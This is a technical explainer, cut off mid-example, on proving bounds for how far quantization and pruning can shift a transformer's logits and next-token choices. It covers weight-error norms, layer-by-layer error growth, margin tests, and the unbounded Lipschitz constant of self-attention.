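# Bounding how far quantization and pruning can change a transformer's output

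## What would a bound on the effect of compression say?

A language model is a function with adjustable constants called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for each possible next token. Most models have 16-bit weights after training, so a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Compression makes a model smaller or faster by changing its weights. Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value from a small set, such as the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. Pruning sets some weights to zero, or removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers.

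The compressed model is a different function from the original. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute the weight perturbation exactly by subtraction; ΔW denotes the perturbation of a single weight matrix W. But the subtraction alone is not enough to determine how far the scores will move on untested text. A bound on the effect of compression would be a proved statement that, for all inputs of a stated kind, no score changes by more than some number e.

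### Why people want one

A developer tests the 16-bit model, and then somebody compresses it and runs the compressed copy. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes quantization as part of the default way to run models locally or cheaply. On average, the copies perform well. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), quantized versions of the Llama-3.1 models kept about 99% of the original's average score on a hard set of benchmarks, and none kept less than 96%.

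Compression can change many of a model's individual answers while leaving its average accuracy nearly the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models quantized under six schemes with their 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the two kinds of switch nearly cancelled out. Pruning more weights from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also barely changed its accuracy but steadily increased the number of switches.

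Kadadekar looked for cases in which compression damages safety. In nine of 51 combinations of model and number format, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten points while quality scores stayed within two points of the baseline or improved. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its text-quality score rose by 8.5. Among copies at 5 to 8 bits in GGUF, a file format popular for local use, no refusal rate moved by more than 2.73 points by the judge's count. The exact figures deserve some caution because the judges were language models and the largest systems had about seven billion parameters. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports a similar mismatch at 3 bits, where 6–21% of test items that had shown no bias began to show it, although perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model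 predicts text) rose by under 11% in the most resilient model.

Testing the compressed copy as well is a good remedy, but tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. If we could prove that the copy picks the same next token as the original on a whole class of inputs, every test result from the original on that class would also hold for the copy, at least when the model always outputs its top-scoring token (greedy decoding).

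### The network in outline

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, write the standard design as a chain of simple updates. Each token begins as a vector of d numbers from a lookup table. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector h for each token, to which every later part of the network adds its output. One transformer block makes two additions:

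h ← h + A(N(h))

h ← h + F(N(h))

N is normalization. The common "root-mean-square" version rescales a vector to length √d, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which by default leaves the vector unchanged. A is self-attention, the only step that mixes information between tokens. It multiplies each normalized vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the softmax function to turn the comparisons into positive shares that sum to one. Finally, it averages the values using those shares and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. F is the feed-forward sublayer, which treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

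After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

Quantization and pruning act mostly on the matrices inside A and F. Removing a whole layer is equivalent to zeroing the last matrix of A and of F, since the block then adds nothing to the stream. Some schemes also round the intermediate vectors as the model runs. The resulting error depends on the input, so it can't be determined from the difference between the original and compressed weights alone.

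### The size of the weight error

The simplest form of quantization is round-to-nearest, which replaces each weight with the closest value on a grid. Suppose a 4096 × 4096 matrix has weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a largest absolute value of 0.1. Let the grid consist of the whole numbers from −7 to 7 times a step s, which uses 15 of the 16 codes that 4 bits offer. For the grid to reach the largest weight, s must be 0.1/7, or 0.0143. A weight of 0.03 is 2.1 steps, so it becomes 2 steps, or 0.0286. No weight moves by more than half a step, 0.0071, which is more than a third of the standard deviation. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 28% of them round to zero.

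The overall size of ΔW is measured with a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a vector or matrix. The Euclidean norm of a vector is its length, and the maximum norm is its largest absolute entry. For matrices, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch the length of a vector, as a factor, and equals the matrix's largest singular value.

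The Lipschitz constant generalizes the spectral norm to functions other than multiplication by a matrix. It is the smallest K such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. For multiplication by a matrix, with Euclidean distance, K is the spectral norm. Many functions have no finite K over all inputs. For example, x² has none because its slope grows without limit. A local Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for inputs within a stated region. For x² between −R and R, it is 2R.

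If all 16.8 million errors in the 4-bit example had their largest possible size and their signs lined up, the spectral norm of ΔW would be 4096 × 0.0071, about 29. Real rounding errors instead spread evenly over one step, which gives them a standard deviation of s/√12, or 0.0041. If they are also independent, random-matrix theory puts the spectral norm of ΔW near 2 × 0.0041 × √4096, about 0.53. The same formula gives W a spectral norm of about 2.6, so the likely perturbation has about a fifth of W's norm, while the worst case has about eleven times W's norm. The ratio between the two estimates for ΔW, 55 here, grows with the square root of the matrix's width.

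Practical schemes usually make the step somewhat smaller by setting it separately for each group of, say, 128 weights. The largest of 128 normally distributed weights is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero, which would reduce the step to roughly 0.008.

Magnitude pruning, the simplest pruning rule, zeroes the weights with the smallest absolute values. If the weights follow a bell curve, zeroing half of them removes everything within 0.67 standard deviations of zero. The removed weights carry only about 7% of the sum of squares, so the relative error in the Frobenius norm is the square root of 0.07, about 27%. If the weights are also independent, the spectral norm of this ΔW is about 0.68. Under these idealized assumptions, deleting half the weights changes the matrix only a little more than 4-bit rounding with a single step size.

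### Two given models, or every model in a range

The figures 0.53 and 29 are answers to different questions. When the original and the compressed model both exist, ΔW is a known matrix and a computer can find its spectral norm. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (Song, Fallon and Li, 2020) uses the norm this way for small image classifiers. It splits the change in one layer's output into three terms, WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx, where Δx is a change in the layer's input. In a compressed network, Δx would be the error arriving from earlier layers, which is how a weight error can grow with depth. The term ΔWx is the layer's own contribution, and its length is at most the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of x. The paper treats a norm above 1 as a sign of large quantization loss, but a fixed cut-off ignores the size of W. The 4-bit example has a norm of only 0.53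 and still loses a fifth of the matrix.

A developer may want a guarantee that covers any 4-bit version users will make, or any hardware that rounds to a given precision, without having a particular copy to measure. Each weight is then known only to lie between a lower and an upper value. A bound for these interval weights has to cover every model in the range, including the one in which all the errors reinforce each other. The analysis by Budzinskiy and colleagues takes this approach. It lets each number x become x(1 + δ) for any δ up to a limit set by the number format, and its result holds for every such rounding. Relative errors suit floating-point formats but fit a coarse integer grid less well, because a weight that rounds to zero has a relative error of 100%.

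One also has to check that the range contains the weights the scheme produces. GPTQ, a widely used 4-bit method, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error from those it has rounded, so a weight can end up more than half a step from its original value.

A single output of the 4-bit matrix shows how much the distinction matters. When d is 4096, normalization gives the input a length of 64, so a typical output of the original matrix has size 1.28.

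| What one knows about ΔW | Inputs covered | Change in one output |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry is within 0.0071 of zero | every vector of length 64 | at most 29 |
| Each entry is within 0.0071 of zero | one typical vector of length 64 | at most 23 |
| Every entry exactly | every vector of length 64 | at most about 17 |
| Every entry exactly | one typical vector of length 64 | about 0.26 |

With interval weights, fixing the input barely tightens the bound, because for any input the intervals include a matrix whose errors all push the output in the same direction. If ΔW is known, the worst input points exactly along a row of ΔW. Ordinary text may never produce that input, but a bound over all vectors of length 64 has to include it. The last row of the table needs no theorem, because one can run both models and compare their outputs, so bounds are useful only for sets of inputs too large to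 test.

### What a claim has to fix

As the table shows, a claim must state which models and inputs it covers. It must also state which norm it uses. Song and colleagues point out that if one measures vectors by their largest entry, the Lipschitz constant of ΔW is its largest row sum of absolute values. For the rounding error in the example, this is about 15, while the same matrix has a constant of 0.53 under ordinary length. Converting a bound from one norm to the other can loosen it by a factor of up to 64 at this width, so a proof that switches norms at every layer gives a much looser bound.

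A bound can also cover either the worst case or an average. A worst-case bound holds for every input in its set. An average might be taken over inputs from some source of text, or over random roundings, and is usually far smaller. Budzinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case bounds are conservative compared with average-case ones. But an average can hide rare, important failures. Encyclopedia text contains hardly any harmful requests, so an average over it would barely reflect the lost refusals that Kadadekar found. Statistical certificates, which limit, with a stated confidence, the share of inputs that go wrong, fall somewhere between the two.

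*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) distinguishes three senses of "the same behaviour". A low-precision network can reproduce the original's outputs, merely be as accurate on the task, or make the same decisions. Bounds on the weight error apply most directly to the outputs, and through them to the decisions, but they do not measure how a changed decision affects accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared two pruning methods on a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, at settings where both had moved the outputs equally far from the original's and changed nearly the same share of tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also takes the size of the activations into account, raised it by 4.8.

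### The margin test

Suppose that compression moves no logit by more than e. The top token's logit falls by at most e and any other token's rises by at most e, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2e. If the logit margin exceeds 2e, the top token cannot change. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states this test and shows the exact condition behind it, that another token overtakes the top token precisely when its logit rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between the two. The factor of 2 cannot be improved if only e is known, but the test can still be stricter than necessary. For example, adding 5 to every logit makes e equal to 5 but changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities, so it is better to bound differences between logits directly where possible.

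Du and colleagues also report numbers that can be used in the test. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two 16-bit formats, which is a much gentler change than 4-bit rounding. The typical (root-mean-square) change in a logit was 0.026, far smaller than the median margin of about 5.9 on prompts where both versions gave the same output. A bound can still fail because of the choice of norm. The two logit vectors, each with 32,000 entries, were 4.63 apart in Euclidean distance. That figure alone implies only that the gap between two tokens changes by at most √2 × 4.63, or about 6.5. This is too loose to certify the median prompt, even though it uses the measured change in the logits and so loses nothing to bounding the error through the network.

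The two outputs differed on 59 of 100 prompts, and there the median margin was around 0.00001, with 30 exact ties. No value of e above zero can guarantee that the token stays the same at a tie. Ties are not rare, since in Felicio's tests of 19 open models, between 0.15% and 6.21% of greedy steps had an exact tie for first place in 16-bit arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also traces changes in greedy output to near-ties. In one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, over 90% of greedy outputs diverged between computing configurations in a 16-bit format, against 2.2% in 32-bit. A guarantee that compression never changes any token is therefore usually false, and a better proof technique would not make it true. A reasonable guarantee is that the token stays the same wherever the margin exceeds 2e.

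Felicio proves a version of the test for probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities. If the top token changes, total variation must be at least half of the original gap between the two highest probabilities. Averaging over positions shows that, for any threshold h, the share of tokens that change is at most the share of positions whose gap is below h, plus twice the mean total variation divided by h. This limit held for every compressed copy Felicio checked. The actual share was typically only 16% of the limit, so the limit was about six times too high but still usable.

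A bound e is sound if compression changes every logit by at most e, for every model and input the bound is meant to cover. The 0.026 measured on TinyLlama is not a sound bound, because it is a typical value on sampled prompts and another prompt may exceed it. A sound bound is vacuous if 2e is larger than any margin the model produces on inputs that people care about. If e is 1, the margin test shows that compression cannot change the top token at any position with a margin above 2. A bound of 1,000 could be equally sound, but no position would have a margin large enough to pass the test.

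## How does a weight error grow from layer to layer?

When compression changes one matrix, it changes that layer's output, so every later layer receives a slightly wrong input. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) calls this the quantization error amplification effect. The standard bound tracks the error one layer at a time. The derivation is simplest for a plain feed-forward network, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies a fixed function σ to every entry. Let x be a layer's input in the original network and x' its input in the compressed one. The compressed matrix is W' = W + ΔW, and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W.

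### Splitting one layer's error

The two networks' products at one layer differ by

W'x' − Wx = ΔW x' + W(x' − x)

The first term is the error this layer adds, and the second is the error from earlier layers multiplied by the original matrix. This split merges two of the three terms used by Song and colleagues. An equivalent form is ΔW x + W'(x' − x), which pairs the weight error with the original input.

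The split is an identity, so inequalities enter only when we take lengths. The new error is at most ‖ΔW‖ times the length of x', and the old error grows by a factor of at most ‖W‖. The function σ makes neither larger if it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never moves two numbers further apart. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has this property. GELU, a smoother function common in language models, has a slope of up to about 1.13, so each layer needs that extra factor, which compounds to about 50 over 32 layers.

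If e_l is the length of the error after layer l, then for a 1-Lipschitz σ

e_l ≤ ‖W_l‖ · e_{l−1} + ‖ΔW_l‖ · ‖x'_{l−1}‖

### Replacing layers one at a time

*When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) derives the bound for the whole network using a series of hybrid networks. For a network of n layers, hybrid l uses compressed weights in its first l layers and original weights in the rest, so hybrid 0 is the original network and hybrid n is the compressed one. The total change in the output is exactly the sum of the n changes from one hybrid to the next.

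Two neighbouring hybrids differ only at layer l. Their earlier layers are identical, so both deliver the same vector x'_{l−1} to that layer, where their products differ by ΔW_l x'_{l−1}. All later layers have the original weights in both hybrids, and together they stretch this difference by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. Adding up the steps gives

change in output ≤ sum over l of ‖ΔW_l‖ · ‖x'_{l−1}‖ · ‖W_{l+1}‖ ⋯ ‖W_n‖

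Houache, Aujol and Traonmilin (2025), in *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks*, prove the same sum by induction, using the maximum norm instead of ordinary length. Each layer's term is the product of the size of its weight error, the size of its input, and the stretching by later layers. Rounding the intermediate vectors as well adds a term for each vector, equal to its rounding error times the constants of the later layers.

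The layers can be replaced in any order. Starting from the last layer instead gives terms that contain the original network's activations and the compressed network's later matrices, which is useful when the original model's activations have already been recorded.

### The closed form

The sum still contains the length of x'_{l−1}. If σ maps zero to zero, a layer lengthens a vector by at most its norm, so for inputs of length at most B the vector x'_{l−1} is no longer than B · ‖W'_1‖ ⋯ ‖W'_{l−1}‖. Now let ε_l be the relative error ‖ΔW_l‖/‖W_l‖. Each compressed norm is at most (1 + ε_k)‖W_k‖, and the term for layer l is at most

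B · ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_n‖ · ε_l (1 + ε_1) ⋯ (1 + ε_{l−1})

The part with the epsilons equals (1 + ε_1) ⋯ (1 + ε_l) minus the same product without its last factor. When we add the terms, everything cancels except the final product and the initial 1:

change in output ≤ B · [∏(1 + ε_l) − 1] · ∏‖W_l‖

When the errors ε_l are small, the bracket is close to their sum. Over ten layers, errors of 1% per layer give 0.105, close to the sum of 0.1, while errors of 20% give 5.2, well above the sum of 2.

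### Where the bound loses tightness

A network could have ten layers, each using the 4-bit matrix from the previous section, with ‖W‖ = 2.6 and a relative error of 20%, followed by a ReLU. The product of the norms is about 14,000, so for an input of norm 64, the formula gives an upper bound of about 4.7 million on the change in the output.

A rough estimate of the typical change is about 290,000 times smaller than the bound. If the ten matrices are independent, each multiplies the length of a typical vector by 1.28. ReLU then removes about half of the squared length, so each layer multiplies the length by about 0.9 overall. Independent rounding errors would change the original output, which has a length of about 24, by about 16, which is still a serious error.

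Most of this gap, a factor of about 38,000, comes from the norms. A vector grows by a factor of 2.6 at every layer only if each layer's output points along the single direction that the next matrix stretches most and ReLU leaves that vector unchanged. The remaining factor of about 7.5 comes from adding ten errors as if they all pointed the same way, when independent errors partly cancel. To measure how much the norms overestimate the growth, Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, compute the factor by which a layer actually stretches the incoming error for each input. This factor can never exceed the layer's norm.

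Yet no formula that uses only B, the norms and the relative errors can improve on this one. If a network has one neuron per layer, positive weights and a positive input, and compression raises each weight by the fraction ε_l, the output changes by exactly the amount in the formula. A tighter bound needs more information about the matrices or the inputs, such as the lengths of intermediate vectors. In a transformer, some of these lengths are known without measurement, because normalization fixes the length of each sublayer's input before the learned gain is applied.

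### Why sensitivity to weights depends on sensitivity to inputs

The layers after layer l respond to a change in their input vector in the same way whether a weight error or a different network input caused it. The output's sensitivity to W_l is therefore at most the size of layer l's input times the Lipschitz constant of the later layers. The product of those layers' norms is a convenient upper bound on that constant, but any method that bounds sensitivity to inputs more tightly also gives a tighter bound on compression error.

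If a later part of the network has no finite Lipschitz constant, as with standard self-attention on unrestricted inputs, the sum gives no finite bound on errors made before it. A local Lipschitz constant, which holds only within a region of inputs, can give a finite bound, but one must then prove that the activations of both the original and the compressed network stay inside that region.

The three factors also suggest which layers should get more bits. Each extra bit roughly halves the bound on a weight's rounding error. Yahyati and colleagues minimize a simplified version of the sum under a fixed memory limit and find that a layer should get one more bit each time its sensitivity per stored weight doubles. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* uses only the norm of ΔW as its indicator, which leaves out the input and downstream factors.

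In practice, a cruder score can be good enough for ranking layers. Houache and colleagues (2026) scored each layer by the length of ΔW_l x_{l−1} on sample images, ignoring the later layers. They tested this on DRUNet, an image denoiser with 32.6 million weights, and measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is better. The original model scored 34.66 decibels, and a uniform 4-bit copy scored 28.98. Distributing the same memory across layers according to the score gave 34.40, almost the same as a much slower method that models interactions between pairs of layers. This supports using the local term to guide allocation for one denoiser, but the score cannot bound the change in output because it omits the downstream factor.

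### Residual connections

Each transformer sublayer changes the residual stream from h to h + G(h). If G has Lipschitz constant L, two streams that differ by some distance before the sublayer differ by at most 1 + L times that distance afterwards. The 1 comes from the stream itself, which passes through unchanged. Let δ_l be the most by which compressing sublayer l can change its own output for a given input. Then

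e_l ≤ (1 + L_l) · e_{l−1} + δ_l

A model with 32 blocks has 64 sublayers. The table gives the bound when all 64 have the same L. In the last column, they also have the same δ.

| L of each sublayer | Growth of an error present at the start | Total if every sublayer adds an error δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ δ |
| 0.1 | about 450 | about 4,400 δ |
| 1/64 | about 2.7 | about 109 δ |

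The product of the factors 1 + L_l is at most the exponential of the sum of the L_l. To keep the growth moderate, the L_l must shrink in inverse proportion to depth so that their sum stays near 1. A layer without a residual connection would shrink earlier errors if its norm were below 1, but the factor 1 + L for a residual layer is never below 1.

The factor 1 + L is also pessimistic because an error grows by that much only if the sublayer's response points in the same direction as the error already in the stream. If the response were always at a right angle to that error, the factor would be √(1 + L²). For L = 0.1, the growth over 64 sublayers would be about 1.4 instead of 450. Real sublayers could do either, and L doesn't measure direction.

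### Pruning lemmas

If compression never raises a layer's norm, the factors 1 + ε drop out of the limit on x'_{l−1}, and the bracket shrinks to ε_1 + … + ε_n. Isik, Weissman and No (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, prove this version with vectors measured by the sum of the absolute values of their entries. The matching matrix norm is the largest column sum of absolute values, and setting entries to zero cannot raise it. Pruning can raise the spectral norm, though. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, and pruning the −1 raises it to 1.62.

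Isik and colleagues use the bound to choose between compressed models. Because the product of the original norms is the same for every candidate, they drop it and minimize the sum of relative errors. For weights that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, they show that the best compression by this measure sets some weights to exactly zero. They also restate an earlier single-layer bound by Lee and colleagues, which led to a pruning score that divides each squared weight by the sum of squared weights in its layer. A bound that is far too large still works for both purposes if it ranks the options correctly.

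Guha, Dubey and Huo (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching*, study a randomized form of magnitude pruning in which smaller weights are more likely to be removed. They assume the weights are normally distributed, which lets them estimate ‖ΔW‖ using random-matrix theory. They then bound each layer's ‖ΔW‖ by t times that estimate, with a failure probability of 1/t. For ten layers and 90% overall confidence, t would have to be about 100. A constant factor in their bound comes from a further condition that no layer's relative error exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of layers. For ten layers, this allows an error of 10%, but removing half the weights in the earlier example changed the matrix by about 26%.

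The aim was to bound the pruned model's error rate on unseen data. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, the resulting bound is at least 10⁷ times smaller than well-known earlier bounds of that kind. This comparison does not show how close the perturbation lemma's bound is to the real change in output.

The relative error may be small in wide networks, but this depends on how the weights are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the relative error does not depend on the width. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2021) considers weights that behave like independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few very large weights carry most of the norm. It shows that, for any share of weights removed, the relative error then falls towards zero as the layers grow, and that a small relative error implies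 a small change in the output. The theorem guarantees that some width is enough for a given error but does not give that width, so it cannot certify a particular model.

### Bounds on the margin

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound how much the gap between two classes' logits can change when each weight moves by up to ε. If only one layer changes, the bound is the product of ε, the sum of the absolute entries of that layer's input, the norms of the layers between it and the last matrix, and the summed absolute difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. If all layers change, they bound the activations by running the network once with every weight at the top of its range (in the first layer, at whichever end matches the sign of the input). This works because their activation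 functions never decrease and never return negative values. The run replaces a product of norms, but the resulting bound covers only one input at a time.

For the last layer alone, their bound is 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of its input's entries. With the 4-bit example's ε of 0.0071 and a typical input of length 64, the bound is about 46. Du and colleagues measured a median margin of about 5.9 on TinyLlama, so with interval weights this coarse, a single layer of this size is enough to make the bound vacuous for a typical prompt.

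Tsai and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the bound as a penalty. They note that the error grows so sharply from layer to layer that training can allow for only small perturbations. Under 2-bit quantization, this network lost about a third as much accuracy as a standard one.

Yahyati and colleagues use their layerwise bound in the margin test of the previous section. They apply the test to recourse, meaning small changes to, say, a loan application that would turn a refusal into an approval. In their experiments, they measured the logit change at each test point. On a census income dataset, their training method raised the share of points with a margin above twice that change from 71% to 86%, and no decision failed at such a point. However, the margin test already guarantees this if the measured change is correct, so the absence of failures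 is not evidence that the layerwise sum is tight.

The assumptions behind these results differ more than their formulas do.

| Work | Activation function | Inputs | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isik and colleagues | 1-Lipschitz, zero at zero | absolute entries sum to at most 1 | no layer's norm rises |
| Guha and colleagues | Lipschitz, with its constant in the product | stated for any input, though the formula implies a size limit | bell-curve weights, randomized pruning |
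| Barsbey and colleagues | ReLU | length at most B | independent heavy-tailed weights, large width |
| Tsai and colleagues | 1-Lipschitz, never negative, never decreasing | one given input | each weight moves by at most ε |
| Yahyati and colleagues | each layer Lipschitz in its input | a ball around one input | limited effect of weight errors within the ball |
| Houache and colleagues (2025) | ReLU; the layerwise sum needs only 1-Lipschitz, zero at zero | entries between −D and D | same biases in both networks |

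### The bound against measured errors

The 2025 paper by Houache and colleagues compares the bound with the error of real quantized networks. They took image classifiers pretrained on the ImageNet dataset, removed the batch normalization, and quantized the weights of the convolutional layers. An earlier bound by Gonon and colleagues used the largest norm of any layer for every layer. Houache and colleagues use each layer's own norm and count only the weights that feed into each output of a convolution. They handle a residual connection by writing the block as two larger matrices, which puts the extra 1 into the second matrix's norm.

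For ResNet18, which has 18 layers, these changes lower the bound from about 10⁴⁰ to about 10³². For MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers, the bound falls from about 10¹⁰⁹ to about 10⁵³, because the network's largest norm is about 101, while the average used in the new bound is about 9. The improved bounds still exceed the measured output error, which was at most around 10³, by factors of roughly 10²⁹ and 10⁵⁰.

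The error was measured on sample images, so the true worst case may be higher. Still, the norms account for nearly all of the bound's size. In ResNet18 the average norm is about 44, and 44 to the 17th power is about 10²⁸. Using the maximum norm adds to the bound's size because its matrix constants are usually much larger than spectral norms.

The bound followed the measured error, up to a constant factor, as the number of bits changed, so it can indicate how much an extra bit helps even though its absolute value doesn't rule anything out. In a further test on fully connected networks with 5 to 11 layers, the new bound grew much more slowly with depth than the old one, but its ratio to the measured error still rose with every added layer.

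## Why does self-attention have no finite Lipschitz constant?

The layerwise sum is finite only if every later layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. Standard self-attention does not have one because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input.

### The input enters three times

Self-attention usually runs several "heads" in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Let x_i be the normalized vector of token i, and let m be the number of entries in a query. One head computes

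q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √m

p_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum over l of exp(s_il))

o_i = sum over j of p_ij v_j

Here s_ij is token i's score for token j, and p_ij is token j's share of the average o_i. Most papers call these shares "attention weights", but the model computes them for each input instead of storing them. A final matrix W_O combines the outputs of the heads.

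The query and key matrices affect the scores only through the score matrix M = W_QᵀW_K/√m, since s_ij = x_iᵀ M x_j. Doubling every token vector quadruples every score, because each score contains two token vectors, whereas doubling a linear layer's input only doubles its output. The attention weights computed from these scores then multiply the values, which also depend on the input.

The multiplications before and after softmax prevent self-attention from having a finite Lipschitz constant. The slope of xy as x varies is y, so the product of two unrestricted quantities has no finite Lipschitz constant. Softmax is not the cause, since its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey that corrects an earlier published value of 1. *Read What Matters* (2026), a paper on compressing the stored keys and values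 of earlier tokens, uses the same constant to bound the change in softmax's outputs by half the change in the scores, with both measured by Euclidean length.

Averaging keeps o_i within the range spanned by the values, which limits how far the output can move. But a very small change in the input can still move it most of the way across that range.

### The theorem and its proof

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unrestricted inputs. The result holds for every p-norm with p from 1 to infinity, including the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and the maximum norm (p = ∞).

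The proof uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function equals the largest norm its Jacobian takes at any input, so if even one entry can grow without limit, there is no finite constant.

Kim and colleagues first treat tokens that are single numbers. Then M is one number a, the score of token j for token i is a·x_i·x_j, and the value matrix can be left out because it is only a fixed multiplier. The derivative of a token's output with respect to the token itself is

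p_ii + a · p_ii · x_i (x_i − o_i) + a · Var_i

where Var_i is the variance of the tokens when each counts in proportion to its share p_ij. Now set x_i to zero. All of token i's scores become zero whatever the other tokens are, so each of the N tokens gets a share of 1/N. The middle term vanishes, and the derivative is 1/N plus a times the ordinary variance of the tokens. The other tokens can be spread as widely as one likes, so this derivative has no upper limit.

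Three tokens are enough to see the effect. If they are 0, R and −R, their variance is 2R²/3, and the derivative at the zero token is

(1 + 2aR²)/3

For a = 1, this is 67 at R = 10 and about 6,700 at R = 100. One factor of R comes from the scores, which change faster when the keys are further apart. The other comes from the values, because a given shift in the shares moves the average further when the values are further apart.

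Small finite changes behave similarly to the infinitesimal changes described by the derivative. With a = 1 and R = 10, moving the zero token to 0.1 changes its scores for R and −R from 0 to 1 and −1. Its output rises from 0 to about 5.8, or 58 times the change in the input. With R = 100, moving the token to 0.01 changes the scores by the same amounts and raises the output to about 58, or 5,800 times the change in the input.

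The same argument applies to tokens with many entries, except that the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together. Adding a bias vector to the queries and keys doesn't generally make the Lipschitz constant finite, because one can usually choose a token whose query is zero after the bias is added. Hiding later tokens from each token, as language models do, doesn't make it finite either, because a zero token in last place still attends to all the others.

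The theorem assumes that none of the weight matrices is zero. This is not enough, because two identical heads with opposite output matrices would cancel and leave a constant function. A trained model is very unlikely to contain heads that cancel exactly.

Kim and colleagues prove this theorem by exhibiting inputs that make the derivative arbitrarily large. Luo and colleagues cite the theorem in their survey, but argue that attention cannot be globally Lipschitz because its known upper bounds grow with the size of the input and the number of tokens. That alone would not prove the claim, since a growing upper bound might be loose.

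### Errors in the query and key matrices

In the theorem the input changes and the stored weights stay fixed, whereas compression changes the weights. The same products nevertheless amplify weight errors. If the query and key matrices change by ΔW_Q and ΔW_K, the score matrix changes by

ΔM = (ΔW_QᵀW_K + W_QᵀΔW_K + ΔW_QᵀΔW_K)/√m

and the score of token j for token i changes by x_iᵀ ΔM x_j. The size of this error is at most ‖ΔM‖ times the lengths of both tokens. In a linear layer the corresponding limit contains only one length. If the tokens are ten times as long, the limit on a linear layer's error rises tenfold and the limit on a score error rises a hundredfold.

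Suppose a head's queries have 128 entries, so that W_Q and W_K are each 128 × 4096, with the same bell-curve weights and rounding errors as the 4-bit example in the first section. Each matrix then has a spectral norm of about 1.5 and an error of norm about 0.31, which limits ‖ΔM‖ to about 0.09. For token vectors of length 64, a score could change by up to about 370. If those vectors point in random directions, a typical score is about 1.6 and its typical error is about 0.5.

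Only differences between score errors affect the tokens' shares. If e_j is the error in token j's score, the ratio of token j's share to token l's changes by a factor of exp(e_j − e_l), so an error common to all tokens has no effect. *DeCo-Attention* (2026), which studies attention computed with low-precision queries and keys, uses this fact to estimate how much each share changes. When the errors are small, the fractional change is the token's score error minus the share-weighted average error. In the 4-bit example, two score errors typically differ by about 0.7, enough to change the ratio of two shares by a factor of 2.

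The estimate becomes inaccurate for larger errors because the exponential grows faster than a straight line. In *DeCo-Attention*'s tests with a 4-bit number format, the estimate was off by 5.9% to 28.5% of the output error in the median head, and by 68.4% to 97.9% of the error pooled over all heads. An analysis that treats softmax as approximately linear can therefore look adequate for most heads but miss most of the total error.

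There is also an exact limit on how much each share can change. If no score changes by more than Δ, each share is multiplied by a factor between exp(−2Δ) and exp(2Δ), however many tokens there are. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) uses this factor to limit how much of the true attention can fall on tokens whose keys remain at 8 bits. With Δ = 0.5, a share can grow by a factor of at most about 2.7. With Δ = 370, the limit is no use because no share can exceed 1 anyway.

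### A small weight error that redirects attention

In the following example, a small change in the score matrix switches attention almost completely. A query (R, R) meets two keys, (R, 0) and (0, R), and the values equal the keys. The score matrix is the identity, so both scores are R² and each key gets half of the attention. Compression then changes the score matrix to

diag(1 + δ, 1 − δ)

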